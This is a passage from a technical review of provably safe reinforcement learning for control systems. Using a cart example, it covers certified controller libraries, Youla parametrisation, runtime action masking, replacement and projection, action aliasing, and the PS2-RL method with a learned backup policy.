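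Certifying a whole region of gains helps the designer more than mixing the soft and stiff laws. Mixing does not make the cart's run from p = −0.8 any faster, because the fastest policy never needs a force between the two. For the cart's V, the certified pairs of gains fill the inside of a parabola, and in any given state they can produce every force that lowers V and no others. In the fastest run in this class, the controller pushes at full force until V is about to rise, eases off just enough to prevent that, and finally brakes at full force.

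| Policy class (peak force 3.2) | Time to come within 5% and stay there |
|---|---|
| Soft and stiff, switched or mixed | 2.34 s |
| Soft, stiff and the law with less damping | 1.24 s |
| All gains under which V falls at least as fast as p² + v² | 0.91 s |
| All gains under which V falls | 0.86 s |
| Full force one way, then the other | 0.84 s |

The run in the third row keeps the cart's wind margin of 0.295 and is less than a tenth of a second slower than full force. So the short library causes nearly all of the loss on this run, and the certificate causes very little. But this run needs a position gain of up to about 22, compared with 4 for the stiff law. Gains that high need faster updates and shorter delays, as the fast laws did on the quadcopter.

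Robust learning model predictive control, a method from 2019, mixes stored inputs instead of gains. The controller keeps the states xᵢ and inputs uᵢ from earlier runs that reached the goal safely. If the current state is a mixture of stored states, Σ wᵢxᵢ, the controller can apply the same mixture of inputs, Σ wᵢuᵢ. In a linear system, the next state is the same mixture of the states that followed the stored ones, so it also lies in the region that the stored states span. If there are disturbances, each stored input must keep the next state in that region under all of them.

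This region can grow as the controller collects more runs, whereas the cart's ellipse is fixed. But the weights have to reproduce the current state, so the controller has less freedom in choosing them than a network that mixes gains, which can output any weights. A program also has to find the weights at every step.

### Classes of stabilising controllers

In 1976, Dante Youla and colleagues showed how to describe every linear controller that stabilises a given linear system. The designer takes one stabilising controller and runs a model of the system alongside it. A filter turns the difference between measured and predicted behaviour into an extra input. Every stable filter gives a stable system, and every stabilising linear controller corresponds to some stable filter. Recent neural versions replace the filter with a recurrent network, which extends the class to nonlinear controllers. The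 network is stable for every setting of its parameters, so training can change them freely.

This class is much larger than any library with a common P, but it guarantees only that the system settles down eventually. Suppose the cart is at rest at p = 0.5 under the soft law when a slight gust bumps it, and the filter responds with an extra force of 4 exp(−t). Ignoring the bump itself, the position is then

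p = (0.5 + 0.5t + 2t²) exp(−t)

The cart comes to rest in the middle as promised, but on the way it reaches p = 1.30, well outside the safe box.

The designer can keep a given set invariant by limiting the size of the extra force. The stiff law alone keeps the cart in its ellipse in any wind up to about 3.4, and the same proof applies to a force that a network adds. A network can therefore add any force between −3.3 and 3.3 to the stiff law, whether or not the network is stable. This leaves almost no margin for real wind. The cart is also no longer guaranteed to come to rest, because V can rise inside the ellipse.

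### Correcting actions at run time

Designers can also let the set of permitted actions change with the state. The induction from the one-step condition still works if, in every state of X, the system executes only actions that lead back into X and at least one such action exists. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods into three groups:

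- Masking: the learner can choose only from the actions that a program has verified as safe in the current state.
- Replacement: the learner proposes any action, and the program swaps an unsafe one for a safe action, either a random one or one from a backup controller.
- Projection: the program executes the safe action closest to the one proposed.

A certified library is a mask that never changes. Replacement and projection are forms of safety filter.

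Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in simulation on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. All three kept the systems safe throughout, while the unrestricted learners still broke limits after their training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action gave the highest average reward and intervened least often.

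Adding a penalty to the reward whenever the program corrected an action improved both replacement and projection. With the penalty, learners using either method earned more reward on average than the unrestricted learners. The correction already guaranteed safety, so the penalty only helped learning.

Projection did worst when the learner received no such penalty. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Masking was easy for a list of actions, but their version for continuous actions worked only when the safe actions formed a box centred in the full range.

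These benchmarks were small, with two and six state variables, and in all of them the learner treated the correction as part of the environment. Later work on projection stopped treating the correction this way.

### Action aliasing

Suppose that in some state the largest safe force on the cart is 0.4. Projection turns proposed forces of 1, 2 and 10 into 0.4, so they all earn the same reward, which doesn't show the learner that 1 was the closest to the safe limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

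The projection's effect on learning depends on where the designer puts it. If it is part of the environment, the learner receives only proposals and rewards, and its estimate of each action's value has to account for the projection. If it is part of the policy, the training program differentiates through it. For the cart, the derivative of the executed force with respect to the proposed force is zero when the proposal is above 0.4, so the learning signal disappears there. With several inputs, the signal disappears only in directions perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions, and the learner can still improve along the boundary.

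Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements, so any difference in performance comes from learning. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy. With a suitable remedy, that arrangement matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and the executed action. If the executed action is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.1 per unit, a proposal of 10 reduces the reward by 0.96 and a proposal of 1 reduces it by 0.06, so the reward again favors proposals closer to 0.4. A fixed penalty for every correction would be the same for both proposals.

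A network that mixes certified gains mostly avoids this problem, because a small change in the weights changes the force, except in states where the gains all produce the same force.

### A learned backup with a small certified core

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* presents PS2-RL, which puts the projection inside the policy. The method avoids the hardest part of the earlier proofs, which is finding and checking one large invariant set.

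The designer certifies only a small base set around a resting state, using a linear feedback law and an ellipsoid on which a quadratic Lyapunov function decreases. In the paper's lane-keeping task, the vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre line, but the base set includes only positions within 0.21 m of it.

A backup policy then has to bring the system back to the base set from further away. The designer trains it by reinforcement learning, with a value of βᴺ for reaching the base set safely in N steps and zero for failing. This value predicts safe returns, whereas the function learned by Hao and colleagues predicted violations. With the vehicle's β of 0.92, the value is 0.43 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.19 for arriving after 20, so the backup learns to return quickly.

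The certified set contains the states from which the backup can safely return the system to the base set within time T, which was 1 second for the vehicle and 2 seconds for the quadrotor. The set is control-invariant because the system can always follow the backup to the base set, where the linear law keeps it. The learned backup needs no separate proof because the controller simulates it from the current state at every step, so a poor backup makes the certified set smaller but not unsafe.

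In the cart example with a force limit of 1, the ellipse that the soft and stiff laws share covers about 15% of the safe box. We can use that ellipse as the base set, with a backup that brakes fully and then drives back to the middle. The backup takes at most four seconds from any state that the controller can keep safe, so with T = 4 the certified set grows to the largest control-invariant set, which covers 67% of the box.

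### The projection layer

The projection is the last layer of the policy network. From the current state, the controller simulates the backup and calculates how each input would change the safety margins along that simulated run. It accepts an input only if each safety margin, and the margin for arriving in the base set, satisfies the barrier condition h' ≥ −α(h), which limits how fast a margin can shrink. These conditions are linear in the input, so finding the closest acceptable input is a quadratic program. The program has 89 inequalities for the vehicle and 110 for the quadrotor.

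The resulting policy is safe for any network parameters, including during training. The main assumptions are that the model is exact, that the system starts in the certified set and that the controller acts often enough.

The paper also proves a universal-approximation theorem, which means the layer does not reduce what the network can express. Let π be any continuous policy that meets the conditions, and suppose an ordinary network comes within ε of π everywhere in a bounded region. Projection leaves π unchanged because π already meets the conditions. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so the projected network is still within ε of π.

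The theorem covers only policies that satisfy the conditions for the given backup, not every safe policy, and it does not show that training finds the best one. PS2-RL can also suffer from action aliasing because its training program differentiates through the projection, though its good results on both tasks suggest that this was not a serious problem there.

### Comparison with penalties of 1 and 1,000

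The tasks are the same as before, with a path to follow that leads out of the safe set. The quadrotor has ten state variables. The penalty learners used the same learning algorithm without the projection layer, with a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the safe set. The paper's tables include worst-case results as well as the averages given earlier.

| Learner | Lane task: safe episodes in the worst training run | Lane task: furthest outside the lane | Quadrotor: safe episodes in the worst training run | Quadrotor: highest above the ceiling |
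|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0% | 8.12 m | 0% | 0.62 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 99.8% | 4 mm |
| Lagrangian | 0% | 1.03 m | 0% | 1.79 m |
| PS2-RL, trained backup | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The larger penalty came close to matching the certified learner, PS2-RL, on safety but not on performance. The quadrotor's speed error was 2.24 m/s with the larger penalty and 0.78 m/s with PS2-RL, and its attitude error was 1.54 radians with the penalty and 0.42 radians with PS2-RL.

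The smaller penalty was a weak baseline in the lane task. At its peak, the reference path is 2.5 m from the centre line, and a vehicle that stays at the edge of the lane loses about 7.6 in tracking reward at every step. The penalty for following the path out of the lane is only 1, so even a perfect learner would leave. A penalty of 10 or 20 might have prevented this and been easier to learn from than 1,000.

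Two other methods show that a runtime check doesn't guarantee good performance. A learner with a conventional barrier function was always safe, but its average position error on the quadrotor was 3.71 m, compared with 0.59 m for PS2-RL, because its filter could adjust the thrust but not the rotation. Model predictive shielding also simulates a learned recovery policy, but it replaces unsafe actions instead of projecting them, and its main policy learns without the shield. It was safe on the quadrotor, with an error of 1.99 m, but it broke the lane limit in 2.2% of episodes, apparently because it switched rapidly between policies near the edge.

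The paper also tested a trained quadrotor policy with the layer removed. The network alone exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by about half a metre on average, so it had not learned to be safe. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it made every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45% lower when the policy was trained through the layer.

Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, had already combined these ideas in a method called RLBUS. It starts with several hand-designed backup policies and trains an additional one to enlarge the set of states from which the system can recover. They demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum and report no safety violations during training.

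### What run-time correction costs

Libraries and mixtures need a model only for the proof, and a mixture adds only a weighted sum at each decision. PS2-RL has to simulate one or two seconds of motion and solve an optimisation problem at every decision. This took 0.34 of the 50 milliseconds between decisions for the vehicle, and 0.62 of the 20 milliseconds for the quadrotor. Constraining the quadrotor by two walls as well as a ceiling raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time to 0.82 milliseconds. All of these times are for a data-centre graphics processor, so a small drone's onboard computer would probably take longer.

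Training the quadrotor's backup took 40 minutes, and training its main policy took almost 13 hours. The computation is feasible in ten dimensions because it avoids a grid over the state space. The simplest correction, replacing an action with one from a backup controller, takes even less computation. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it needs only one safe action, so the computation does not grow with the number of actions, while the computation for masking a list of actions grows in proportion to the list's length.

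| | Library or mixture | PS2-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Work at each decision | evaluate a network and a formula | also simulate the backup and solve a quadratic program |
| Model needed during operation | no | yes |
| Proof needed in advance | a common P for all laws | a small base set |
| Safe action available | always, inside the certified set | always, inside the certified set, if the model is exact |

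Inside the certified set, the backup's own action always meets the conditions, so the quadratic program always has a solution. But the theorem assumes that the system has no disturbances and that the conditions hold along the whole simulated run, while the implementation checks them at a finite number of points and solves the quadratic program to a small tolerance. The paper leaves uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

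A gust can also push the system out of the certified set. The quadratic program may then have no solution, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as the backup policy or the last plan that worked. By contrast, V falls under every mixture of the laws in the cart's library even outside the ellipse, as long as the motor can deliver the force. The cart therefore returns to the ellipse, although it may leave the safe box on the way.
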